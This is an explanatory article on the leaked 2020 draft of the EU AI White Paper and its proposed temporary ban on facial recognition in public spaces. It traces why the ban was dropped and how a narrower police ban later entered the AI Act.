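# The leaked 2020 draft of the EU's AI White Paper and its proposed facial recognition ban

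## What the leaked draft said about facial recognition

In January 2020 several news organisations obtained a draft of the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, the policy paper that later led to the EU's AI Act. In one passage, Commission officials raised the idea of a temporary ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public spaces, but advised against it. Many reports mentioned the possible ban and left out the advice against it. The Commission published the final White Paper on 19 February 2020 without a ban.

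The Commission is the EU's executive, and it drafts the laws on which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then vote. At an earlier stage, it issues a white paper, a non-binding document that sets out policy options for consultation. The AI white paper had a deadline because Ursula von der Leyen, who took office as Commission President on 1 December 2019, had promised to act on AI within her first 100 days, which would end in early March. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, quote her pledge to put forward "legislation" in that time, a much bigger step than a consultation paper.

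### The leak

Politico reported on the leaked draft on the evening of 16 January 2020, in Delcker and Smith-Meyer (2020), *EU considers temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces*. Reuters ran its own report the same day, which Brasuell (2020), in *EU Could Ban Facial Recognition Tech in Public*, credits to Foo Yun Chee. On 17 January, Bloomberg published Drozdiak (2020), *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, and Euractiv published Stolton (2020), *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*. Euractiv put the 18-page draft online, as did the civil liberties group Statewatch, with its article *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. The draft was titled "Structure for the White Paper on artificial intelligence – a European approach".

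The leaked draft dates from December 2019, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* and The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. Agence Europe's reporters also read a version dated 21 January that no longer included the moratorium, so officials were probably rewriting the passage the same week it made the news.

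### Verification, identification and the law in force

Facial recognition software reduces a picture of a face to a set of measurements and compares them with measurements from other pictures. Verification compares one face with one stored image to check that a person is who they say they are, as at a passport gate, where the traveller knows what is happening. Remote biometric identification identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The people in view need not cooperate or even notice, and the software has to examine everyone in view to find a match. Police can use it in real time, as people pass the camera, or later, on recorded footage.

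Two EU laws already restricted facial recognition by 2019. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person, with ten exceptions. One is explicit consent, which is hard to get from everyone who passes a camera in a public place. Others cover employment and social security law, vital interests, members of political, religious and similar non-profit bodies, data that people have clearly made public themselves, legal claims, health care, public health, and archives and research. The exception most relevant to cameras in public places is "substantial public interest", which requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate to the aim and provides safeguards for the people affected.

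The GDPR does not apply to police and prosecutors when they prevent or investigate crime. They come under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose Article 10 allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by EU or national law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has plainly made public.

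Both laws therefore leave much of the decision to national parliaments. A government that wanted facial recognition in its stations could seek a law authorising it, then defend that law in court as necessary and proportionate. An EU moratorium would have removed most of that choice for some years.

### European practice before 2020

Several governments were preparing to use facial recognition. Stolton reported that Germany wanted to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and that France planned a legal framework for building it into video surveillance. According to a January 2020 press report on cur.at, France was also about to let citizens log in to secure government websites with their faces, which is verification rather than identification. The same report lists three British police forces (London's Metropolitan Police, South Wales and Leicestershire)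 that were testing identification. The High Court had ruled in September 2019 that the South Wales force acted lawfully, but the Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in August 2020.

Some data protection authorities opposed uses of facial recognition. Sweden's authority fined a municipality €20,000 because a school had used it to register attendance, and the French authority, the CNIL, objected that the technology breached the GDPR's rules on consent. In Hamburg, police had used recognition software to search footage of the riots at the 2017 G20 summit. According to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance*, the city's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, saw no legal ground for storing the biometric data of crowds of innocent people, but a court initially ruled against him.

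The German station plan followed a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which the federal police ran from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018. DW reported that about 300 volunteers who used the station regularly supplied photographs and carried transponders, so that the police knew when they had walked past. The police tested whether three manufacturers' systems could pick them out of the crowd. The database held good-quality portraits for the first six months, then stills from the station's own cameras to simulate the poorer pictures that police often have of suspects.

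The police published their results in October 2018. Members of parliament from the party Die Linke quoted the rates in a set of written questions, which appear with the government's answers in Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The government put the station's traffic at 106,000 people a day. Multiplying that by each false-alarm rate gives the last column here:

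| Set-up | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alerts per 106,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | about 710 |
| Second phase, alert if any system reports a match | over 80% | 0.34% | about 360 |
| Second phase, alert only if the systems agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | about 0.2 |

If ten wanted people passed through in a day, the police would catch seven or eight of them at the first-phase rates and receive about 710 alerts about other people, so roughly one alert in a hundred would be right. Thomas de Maizière, the interior minister at the time of the trial, correctly said that fewer than 1% of results were false alerts, but in a busy station that still means hundreds of people a day. Requiring the systems to agree nearly eliminates false alerts but misses about one wanted person in three.

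These figures are rough. The trial cameras covered only about 26,000 people a day, so 710 is an estimate for a station with cameras throughout. The government's raw counts for the first half-year, 4,397 false alerts among some 930,000 people, give a rate of 0.47%, or about 500 a day. The MPs calculated the best-known figure, 600 a day, from the 0.67% rate and an assumed 90,000 passengers a day. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric recognition systems* repeats that figure beside an error rate of one in 200, but the two are consistent only if 120,000 people use the station each day. According to the MPs, the police projected 1,020 false alerts a day for a system of 15 cameras, presumably because each camera adds another chance of error.

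The MPs argued that a larger watchlist would push the number up further. The government replied that an officer would look at every alert and dismiss the wrong ones, but conceded that nobody had tested this step. It also didn't give the breakdown of volunteers by skin colour that the MPs had asked for. In December 2019, a US government study found that current algorithms were significantly less accurate on African-American and Asian faces than on Caucasian ones.

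The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the police of making the results look better than they were. But Horst Seehofer, who had succeeded de Maizière, announced that the system had proved itself so well that "its broad implementation is now possible", DW reported.

### The five options

Commission officials wrote the draft with plans of this kind under way. Most of it concerned AI in general, and its regulatory part consisted of five options, which Eurosmart's *AI*, a summary by a digital security industry association, sets out one by one:

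1. Voluntary labelling. Developers and users of AI could choose to meet requirements for "ethical/trustworthy AI" and carry a label. The requirements would bind only those who had opted in.
2. Requirements for public administration, and for facial recognition. Public bodies would have to assess the impact of the algorithms they used, check their quality, offer redress and report on results, much as a Canadian directive on automated decisions demands. The moratorium appeared under this heading.
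3. Binding requirements for high-risk applications, with existing law for everything else.
4. Changes to EU safety and liability law, including the directives on product safety, machinery, radio equipment and product liability.
5. Governance, meaning national authorities that would monitor and enforce the rules.

The officials favoured a combination of options 3, 4 and 5. They considered policing a high-risk sector, along with health care, transport and the judiciary, so their plan would have regulated police use of facial recognition. To count as high-risk, an application also had to be capable of producing legal effects for someone, or of causing injury, death or significant material damage. Stolton wrote that meeting either criterion was enough, but Gasparotti and Harta, like Eurosmart, read the draft as requiring both. High-risk uses would be lawful if they met the requirements, so police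 could have continued scanning crowds under certain conditions.

### The ban, clause by clause

The draft said that a future framework "could" include a time-limited ban on facial recognition. It then described what such a ban would mean, and that description was also conditional.

The ban would have applied to "private or public actors", so a shopping centre would have faced the same prohibition as a police force. This made the ban the widest part of option 2. Gasparotti and Harta point out that the rest of the option would not have covered private companies.

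The ban would have applied to "facial recognition technology" "in public spaces", without distinguishing verification from identification. Read literally, it could have stopped a face-matching gate in an airport hall as well as a camera scanning the crowd for suspects, even though a false match at the gate affects one traveller, who is there with a passport. A law would have needed to define public space and probably to define the technology more narrowly.

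The ban would have lasted "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)". It could not have begun in 2020, because the Commission would first have had to propose a law, and Parliament and the member states' governments would have had to pass it. That process took more than four years for the GDPR.

The officials wanted to use the time to develop "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts of this technology" and measures for managing its risks. They were assuming that the risks might be manageable and that facial recognition could return to public spaces once there was a way to assess it. More than 100 organisations and several hundred experts had already signed a petition for a similar moratorium in autumn 2019, according to EPIC's *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020). They too wanted legal rules and technical standards in place before any further deployment.

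The temporary ban would have had exceptions, notably for research and development and for security purposes, the latter subject to a court decision. The research exception fits the ban's purpose, because nobody can develop a way to assess the technology without running it. The security exception might have removed much of the ban's effect. The German plan for stations and airports was a security project, and its fate would have depended on whether a court had to approve each search for a named suspect or could approve a whole installation at once. Case-by-case approval would have let police use facial recognition in particular cases, but not to scan every passer-by continuously. If courts could approve whole installations, the ban would have mainly affected shops and stadiums.

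### The case against it

In the passage that Drozdiak quoted, the officials then called a ban "far-reaching" and warned that it could slow the technology's development and uptake. They therefore preferred "to focus at this stage on full implementation" of the GDPR.

The argument that a ban would hamper development had some support. Gasparotti and Harta, whose think tank cep generally favours market solutions, granted that facial recognition challenges fundamental rights more than many other uses of AI do. They still thought that a complete ban could hold back European firms in a market that non-European companies already dominated. The exception for research partly addresses this concern, but a company that is allowed to do research but not to sell has little reason to invest. The argument about uptake is weaker, since delaying uptake was the purpose of a moratorium. It counts against the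 ban only if one already expects the benefits of using the technology in those years to outweigh the harm.

The draft preferred full implementation of the GDPR, but the GDPR does not govern police work, where the largest plans for facial recognition lay. It binds shops, schools and municipalities, and the Swedish fine shows that an authority can enforce it effectively. The German stations would still have been subject to the Law Enforcement Directive and whatever law the German parliament chose to pass. Drozdiak paraphrases the officials as pointing to existing data protection laws in general, which would cover police work at least formally, but the sentence that Statewatch quotes names only the GDPR.

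### "EU proposes ban"

The officials did not recommend the option that included the moratorium, and they also argued against the moratorium itself. A person familiar with the draft told The Irish Times that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the idea.

Coverage of the draft tended to overstate its support for a ban. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* says in its text only that the EU was considering one. *EU Commission grapples with regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), from the law firm Nixon Peabody, also says the Commission proposed the ban, and adds that the Commission acknowledged it might harm the technology. Politico's "considering" was more accurate but still too strong, because the draft recommended a different approach.

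Some early coverage was more accurate. On 17 January, Drozdiak reported for Bloomberg that the facial recognition ban was not among the recommended options. The same day, TechCrunch put the favoured approach in its headline, in Lomas (2020), *EU lawmakers are eyeing risk-based rules for AI, per leaked white paper*. The reading that the draft proposed a ban persisted into February, when the BBC's *EU plans new rules for AI but experts seek more detail* still said the leaked draft had suggested that a ban "would be proposed". MIT Technology Review reported criticism that the published criteria were much weaker than the leaked ones, with the dropped moratorium as the example.

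## How the ban was dropped before publication

The moratorium was dropped within a week of the leak, and possibly before it. Politico reported the proposal on 16 January 2020, and the next draft to reach the press, dated 21 January, no longer contained it. On 20 January, two of the technology industry's most senior executives were in Brussels, where they publicly disagreed about the ban and had private meetings with commissioners.

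### Pichai and Smith in Brussels

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, spoke at *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020), a lunchtime event at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times, he wanted governments to regulate facial recognition sooner rather than later because people could use it for nefarious purposes. He suggested that "maybe there's a waiting period" first, and left the decision to governments. Reuters described this as backing for the ban, though the backing was mild. Google also had less to lose than companies that sold the technology, because it had announced in December that its cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out safeguards.

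Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, opposed a ban, comparing it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. He said governments should first identify the problems and then write rules against mass surveillance. The Commission's officials had taken much the same view in December, preferring requirements for high-risk uses to a moratorium.

He said a ban would, for example, stop charities from using facial recognition to find missing children. But the draft ban covered only public spaces, so a charity could still have compared photographs in its own files. To scan a station for a missing child, it would probably have had to use the exception for security purposes and get a court's approval.

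Smith also argued that the only way to make technology better is to use it. His argument conflicts with the purpose of the moratorium, though the draft's research exception would have allowed some testing in the meantime. At Südkreuz, the German police had measured error rates before any wider deployment.

Earlier in January, the US government had published AI guidelines meant to keep its own regulators from overreaching, and it urged Europe to avoid aggressive AI rules. Reuters reported no American comment on the facial recognition passage itself.

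### The meetings behind closed doors

Pichai took the same position in private, according to Petitjean's Agence Europe report, *Industry giants make their voices heard*. He told Vice-Presidents Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager that he supported a moratorium, and that Google did not provide the technology because of its harmful effects. Vestager was in charge of digital policy, so she was largely responsible for the White Paper. Also on 20 January, the CCIA, a technology industry lobby, wrote to her and two other commissioners to oppose any general law on AI and ask for targeted rules instead. Petitjean does not report that the letter mentioned facial recognition.

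Smith met Vestager the same day, as well as Věra Jourová, another vice-president, and Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner. The next day Stolton, the Euractiv journalist who had reported on the leak, asked the Commission for minutes of these meetings and for its correspondence with Microsoft. He filed a parallel request about Google. The Commission replied in March with 22 documents, including minutes of Smith's meetings with Vestager and Reynders, an email from Microsoft dated 21 January, and a note of a meeting on 17 January between Google and the Commission's industry department. The titles identify the meetings but don't show whether anyone raised facial recognition.

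None of the titles refers to minutes of Pichai's meetings with Vestager or Timmermans, and two later requests did not produce any. Fanta (2024), in *2020-01-20 Google meeting*, asked for everything on Vestager's meeting and received two emails about arranging it. The file released to Duffy (2024), in *2020-01-16 Google Meeting*, contains officials' briefings for Timmermans. Going by their titles, the briefings dealt mostly with climate policy, along with self-driving vehicles and disinformation about climate change. Petitjean's report is therefore the main evidence of what Pichai said in private, and according to that report he argued for the moratorium.

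### The draft of 21 January

Agence Europe found that officials had removed the entire option containing the moratorium from the new 20-page draft, including its specific obligations for public administrations. They had kept voluntary labelling and added a sentence warning against an overly prescriptive framework that would burden small companies.

The officials replaced the moratorium with a statement that the effects on fundamental rights vary with the purpose, context and scope of the system. They proposed specific criteria for remote biometric identification, including criteria for accuracy in some cases. According to Identity Week's *EU seeks clear criteria for use of biometrics*, they said they did not judge the technology as a whole because they lacked information about how people were using these systems. In December, officials had treated this lack of information as a reason to consider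 a pause.

Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* quotes one sentence that went further in accepting the technology. The officials wrote that if anyone used biometric data for mass surveillance, there must be "clear criteria about which individuals should be identified". A watchlist limited to terrorism suspects would meet that requirement. It would keep people from being listed without good reason, but the cameras would still have to scan everyone who walked past.

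Reuters reported, in a story carried by Gadgets 360 (2020), that the Commission was still seeking feedback on the leaked draft and might change it.

### "No decision"

On 27 January, six days after the date on the new draft, Vestager told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that the Commission had not yet decided on a moratorium. This was formally correct, since a working draft does not commit the Commission. Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* reports that the committee's members were divided. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, spoke for a moratorium, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, spoke against it. Competition Policy International's *Vestager Wants "Particularly High" AI Standards* reports that Vestager warned that some uses of facial recognition could threaten data protection and the right to assemble. She also told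 the committee that the technology could be useful in some areas.

Some journalists continued to expect a ban. The Guardian wrote on 5 February that the Commission would announce one that month. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Parliament says it will not use facial recognition technology* (2020) reproduces the passage.

The Financial Times corrected that expectation a week before publication, in the report that The Irish Times carried. It quoted the person who said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the ban. A second source, who had direct knowledge of the talks, said that a full ban was very popular with civil rights campaigners, but that "the security community is against the ban because they think it's a good tool". Others following the discussions expected the Commission to settle on case-by-case bans and closer scrutiny. The Commission declined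 to comment.

The Financial Times had also seen a newer draft, in which officials wrote that facial recognition was prone to inaccuracy and could be used for identity fraud. They left member states to decide how and when to permit it, but recommended that independent bodies assess each proposed public use. Police forces would therefore have had to justify each installation to an outside body. The published passage on biometrics does not include this recommendation.

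### Vestager's two remarks

Reich's *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition* dates Vestager's press briefing to Thursday 13 February. In one of two remarks that became well known, she said that "GDPR would say 'don't use it', because you cannot get consent". The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) takes the quotation from Euractiv.

She was right about consent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had made the same point the previous October in *Facial recognition* (2019), noting that people who need to enter a public space covered by facial recognition cannot opt out, let alone opt in. But consent is only one of the GDPR's exceptions. The Supervisor added that under the public interest exception, national and EU legislators decide when such use is necessary and proportionate.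 A shop that relied on its customers' consent would therefore be breaking the law, but an airport operator might not be if parliament had passed a suitable act.

Police come under the Law Enforcement Directive, so her remark does not settle whether they can use facial recognition. The Next Web noted that Britain's data protection regulator had allowed police to use facial recognition cameras as strictly necessary. "Don't use it" accurately describes the law for most private companies, but not for the police forces with the largest plans for the technology.

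In her other remark, Vestager said the White Paper would propose "in a very lawyered up language" to pause and work out whether any circumstances justified remote facial recognition. She explained the urgency by comparing facial recognition with security cameras in city centres. A city puts up one camera, finds a blind spot and adds another, until cameras are everywhere. She was also frightened by reports from Hong Kong that protesters had received messages saying the authorities knew where they were.

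Vestager would only recommend that authorities and companies be careful, according to the AFP news agency report that Saudi Gazette published as *Fear of Big Brother guides EU rules on AI* (2020). A request for caution is unlikely to stop cameras that spread one at a time, which is a good argument for a moratorium. But AFP added that a ban or moratorium would have required the backing of member states. The binding rules on high-risk AI that the Commission did propose also required it, but several of those governments wanted to use facial recognition themselves.

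### The published text

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) appeared on 19 February. It replaced the draft's loose phrase "facial recognition technology" with a definition of remote biometric identification. Under this definition, a system must identify several people by comparing them with a database, and do so remotely, in a public place and "in a continuous or ongoing manner". It may use fingerprints, irises or vein patterns as well as faces.

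The definition excludes passport gates, because the Commission put verification in a separate category and gave automated border gates as its example. The cameras at Südkreuz would clearly have counted as remote identification. Comparing one still from a robbery with a database of photographs probably falls outside the definition, because the search is neither continuous nor aimed at several people. The Hamburg police's search of footage from the G20 riots is harder to place. It covered crowds in public places, but only after the event, and the Commission did not explain whether "ongoing" included retrospective searches.

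The White Paper's general test for high-risk AI required both a risky sector and a risky use. The Commission's examples of risky sectors were health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. Shops and stadiums were not among them. The Commission made an exception for remote biometric identification, which would "always" count as high-risk, whatever the sector. The plan therefore covered private companies as well as public bodies, as the moratorium would have done.

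High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and undergo an assessment before use. Some of these requirements relate to the problems in the German trial. A supplier would have to state its system's expected accuracy and train it on data that adequately represented different ethnic groups. The requirements would not stop the police from scanning a crowd with a system that passed the assessment.

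The Commission also announced "specific requirements for remote biometric identification", but the section with that title contains no requirements. It lists the rights at stake, including dignity, privacy and freedom of assembly, then summarises existing law and announces a debate.

In that summary, the Commission described biometric identification as prohibited in principle. It named substantial public interest as the main exception in the GDPR. Six days earlier, Vestager had mentioned only consent. The Commission said police use requires strict necessity, legal authorisation and safeguards. It concluded that remote biometric identification is lawful only where it is "duly justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards". This summarises the conditions fairly, although only the GDPR starts from a prohibition.

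The promised debate was to cover "the specific circumstances, if any, which might justify such use", along with common safeguards. The Commission called for it because of possible public concern and the risk that national rules would fragment the EU's market. The words "if any" allowed for the answer that no circumstances justified such use, which would have meant a permanent ban rather than one of three to five years. In the January draft, officials had instead asked whom a mass surveillance system should identify. But the debate was not binding, and until it produced a law, governments could go on authorising facial recognition as before.

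### Criticism from both sides

Rights groups objected to that gap. Diego Naranjo, head of policy at the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), said the EU urgently needed to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance before anyone fully understood its effects. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reproduces his comment from EUobserver, along with Vestager's answer that the Commission would hold a broad European debate. Vestager's answer did not resolve Naranjo's complaint, because she accepted that the effects were uncertain but left police free to proceed in the meantime.

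Writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Reich predicted that police would increasingly use facial recognition as they saw fit, often relying on doubtful interpretations of national law. She worried that people would stop attending protests or speaking openly if cameras could identify them. She hoped the 12-week consultation on the White Paper would lead to a change of course.

Kayser-Bril made a broader criticism in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group. Kayser-Bril argued that the Commission treated the benefits of AI as real and its risks as minor problems to correct, and that it did not seem to consider prohibition an option. This is true of the requirements the Commission proposed, but Kayser-Bril overlooks the words "if any". In its published questions and answers, quoted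 in IAPP's *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data*, the Commission repeated that facial recognition was prohibited in principle and that the debate would be about possible exceptions. On that reading, a ban already existed and a moratorium was unnecessary, but Germany and France were planning to use the exceptions.

In July 2020, the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, who advises the member states' governments, made the opposite complaint in *Contribution of the EU CTC regarding the Commission communications* (2020), that the Commission saw police uses of AI almost entirely as risks. The Coordinator wrote that properly regulated facial recognition could find missing persons, identify terrorists at borders and help build admissible evidence.

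### Why the ban disappeared

The moratorium was most likely dropped because it had no strong supporter inside the Commission when officials shortened the draft. They had advised against it from the start, and they removed it along with the rest of its option. This fits the Financial Times' report that the departments had never seriously discussed it. Lack of support cannot be the whole explanation, though, because voluntary labelling was not a favoured option in December either, yet it remained in the published White Paper. A facial recognition ban also had opponents, while hardly anyone objected to labelling.

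Security interests are the most likely source of that opposition. Germany and France had plans that a ban could have disrupted, although the Financial Times reported in February that the German authorities had recently backed away from theirs. The Commission was also looking into facial recognition for police. According to Stolton, it had hired the consultancy Deloitte for €700,000 to study whether police forces could exchange facial images through the Prüm system, which they already used to share other data. That project concerned searches in police databases rather than cameras in the street, so the ban might not have affected it. The only direct evidence comes from one anonymous source, who described the security community's views but not its actions.

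The argument that company lobbying got the ban dropped rests mostly on timing. A draft is dated the day after Smith met three commissioners, which looks suspicious. Mondaq's *EU Commission publishes its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the ban disappeared after stakeholders objected to the leaked draft. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher quoted by the Financial Times, accused the Commission of risking civil liberties "in the name of profit".

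But Pichai was in Brussels on the same day and argued for a moratorium, so the two companies wanted different outcomes. The CCIA did not get what it asked for, since the January draft still proposed a general framework for AI. Officials would also have had about a day after the meetings to change the draft, which they had revised in other ways too. They could have deleted one passage in that time, but they could equally have deleted it in early January, since the draft's date gives only the latest day they could have done so. Lobbying may have helped to keep the ban out afterwards, but Mark Zuckerberg's visit to Vestager and two other commissioners came too late even for that. Agence Europe dates the visit to 17 February, four days after Vestager described the final approach to reporters.

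Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, told MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a political tactic. That may be true in general, but it doesn't explain this case well, because officials who wanted a strong opening position are unlikely to have argued against it in the same passage.

Comments from the Commission's departments on the December draft, or drafts from the weeks before 21 January, could show who removed the moratorium and when. The files released to Stolton cover contacts with Google and Microsoft because he asked about those companies. Any objection from an interior ministry or a police force would be in other files.

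## How a narrower ban entered the AI Act

The debate that the Commission had promised in the White Paper started with a public consultation. An online survey ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, and more than 1,250 people and organisations sent comments. Four years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans police from identifying people in real time in public places except in listed cases. The ban is narrower than the moratorium proposed in the leaked draft, but it has no end date.

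### The consultation

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a study that officials published alongside their proposal for the AI Act, gives the answers on remote biometric identification in public spaces:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Ban it in general | 28% |
| Adopt a specific EU guideline or law before anyone may use it | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases and under conditions | 15% |
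| Add further requirements to those in the White Paper | 4.5% |
| No further guidelines or rules | 6.2% |

The remaining 17% or so presumably had no opinion or skipped the question. Only 28% wanted a general ban, but the 29.2% who wanted EU rules first also wanted a delay. Together, 57% of respondents favored something close to a moratorium, although a quick guideline could have ended the delay within months.

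Private citizens were the most supportive of a ban, at 55.4%. They made up 35% of all respondents, so they probably account for about two thirds of the support for a ban. Among civil society organisations, 29.5% wanted a ban and 36.2% wanted EU rules first. Businesses were more likely to favour allowing the technology under conditions (23.7%) or to have no opinion (30.2%).

People chose whether to respond, so these shares don't measure public opinion. Those who answer a Commission survey on AI policy are likely to have strong views or a commercial interest. The low support for leaving the rules unchanged is harder to explain by self-selection, because companies that sell the technology had a strong reason to take part.

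Because of this result, a ban remained a possibility for a while. In September 2020, Commission official Kilian Gross cited the 28% and said the consultation had shown many concerns about remote identification, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*.

### The Supervisor's call for a moratorium

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wanted the pause that the Commission had dropped. Its opinion of 29 June 2020 supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces (EDPS, 2020). The moratorium would cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. A ban on facial recognition alone would have let an operator switch to software that recognises people by how they walk.

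This moratorium had no fixed length and would have lasted until the EU and its member states had held "an informed and democratic debate" and put safeguards in place, including a comprehensive legal framework. The pause in the leaked draft was meant to allow time to work out how to assess the technology, but the Supervisor also wanted time to decide whether it was desirable at all. The Commission planned to hold its own debate while the technology remained in use.

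One reason was that cameras and software, once installed, are easy to put to other uses. The EDPS cited suggestions that spring to use such systems against the pandemic, to check whether passers-by kept their distance or wore masks. He also warned that operators often present an installation as a mere experiment and can easily expand it later.

The Commission had consulted the Supervisor on the draft White Paper on 29 January, eight days after the date on the version without the moratorium. He sent informal comments before the paper was published, but the opinion does not include them.

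### The options the Commission weighed

In the impact assessment, officials compared several kinds of law, from voluntary labelling to binding requirements for all AI. They chose binding requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. For remote biometric identification in public spaces, they considered three approaches.

Officials preferred the option of prohibiting some uses of facial recognition and allowing others under strict conditions. The conditions would limit who could be on a watchlist, what could trigger a search, and where and for how long police could run it. Officials also considered requiring the user to submit a data protection assessment to the national authority, which could then object.

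Another option was to apply only the general requirements for high-risk AI. The officials rejected this because it would leave too much room for arbitrary use.

The third was the complete ban that some civil society organisations wanted. Officials rejected it because it would prevent police from using the technology in "duly justified limited cases", such as an imminent terrorist threat, or a serious crime that clear evidence suggests will happen at a particular place and time. This argument is weak as it stands, since any complete ban rules out justified uses. The officials needed to show that this loss outweighs the gain, but their discussion of the ban gives no indication of how often such cases occur or how much live identification helps in them. It also doesn't mention a temporary ban, although their colleagues had described one fifteen months earlier.

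France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had defended police use of remote biometric identification in the consultation, saying it might be justified for important reasons of public security, under strict legal conditions. Elsewhere, the Greek police had signed a €4 million contract for a "smart policing" project in 2019, and Italy was considering facial recognition in all its football stadiums.

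### The April 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. On the eve of publication, 40 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*.

Under the Commission's proposal, police could not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to:

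- search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- find, identify or prosecute someone who had committed, or was suspected of, one of 32 types of offence, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

The 32 types of crime came from the EU's rules on arrest warrants. They include terrorism, murder and rape, but also swindling, product piracy and helping someone enter a country illegally. A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, in advance unless the case was too urgent to wait. Police could rely on any of the exceptions only if their member state chose to pass its own law allowing it.

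The ban applied only to law enforcement. In *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, a report on a workshop they organised with Microsoft, Christakis and Becuywe (2021) list uses it did not cover. A supermarket could scan shoppers for known thieves, and a stadium could scan for banned fans, if they satisfied the GDPR. Police could also run a still from a robbery, or hours of recorded footage, through a database. Suppliers of all these systems would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

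Unlike the leaked moratorium, the AI Act's ban was permanent, but it applied only to live identification by police. Its exceptions were similar to the leaked draft's exception for security purposes, though more detailed.

In October 2020, Parliament had recommended letting only public authorities, not companies, identify people remotely in public areas, and only under strict conditions. The Commission's officials described their plan as "overall consistent" with this position. The plan was consistent with it on the conditions for police, but took almost the opposite approach to companies.

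### Arguments for a full ban and for exceptions

The Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded in a joint opinion in June 2021. The opinion called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", by companies as well as police (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The Supervisor had asked for a moratorium a year earlier.

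Their best argument was that, under the exception for suspects, the number of people wanted for serious crimes will almost always be "high enough" to justify running the system continuously. A large city always has someone wanted for fraud or drug trafficking. If each of these people justifies a search, the searches add up to permanent surveillance of everyone who walks past the cameras.

A judge would have to approve each use and limit it in time and place, but the data protection authorities knew of these conditions and did not expect them to be enough. Whether they were right depends on how strict the judges are. A judge who asks for evidence that a suspect will be at a particular station on a particular day will approve few searches, while one who requires only evidence that the suspect lives in the city could approve a great many.

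The authorities also objected to the line between live and retrospective identification. The Commission had justified it by saying that a live match has immediate effects, which leave little time to check for errors. That difference matters to someone whom officers stop in the street by mistake, but much less to a protester who fears that police will identify everyone in the crowd from recordings the next day. The authorities thought such searches would discourage people from demonstrating, and pointed out that a system can identify thousands of people within hours.

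In a joint statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the heads of the two bodies, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said remote biometric identification in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". More accurate software would not resolve this objection, because a system that made no mistakes would end anonymity more thoroughly.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network that had criticised the White Paper, and other groups campaigned under the name Reclaim Your Face for a ban. The Commission registered a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that it must consider if a million people sign, for a ban on "biometric mass surveillance practices". The petition did not get that many signatures.

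The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament relied more on accuracy, citing error rates of up to 99% in *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*. The Südkreuz trial showed that this figure is plausible as the share of alerts that are wrong, but not as the share of passers-by whom the software misidentifies. Accuracy is also a risky basis for a permanent ban, because the case weakens as the software improves.

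Governments and centre-right politicians defended exceptions mainly by pointing to emergencies. If police know that a particular man is about to attack a railway station and have his photograph, a full ban would stop them from using the station's cameras to find him. Few people would want that result, and it is the strongest argument for an exception. But the cameras can help only if somebody has already installed them and connected them to facial recognition software. Police cannot know which station they will need, so they have a reason to equip many, and the Supervisor's warning about new uses applies to every station they equip.

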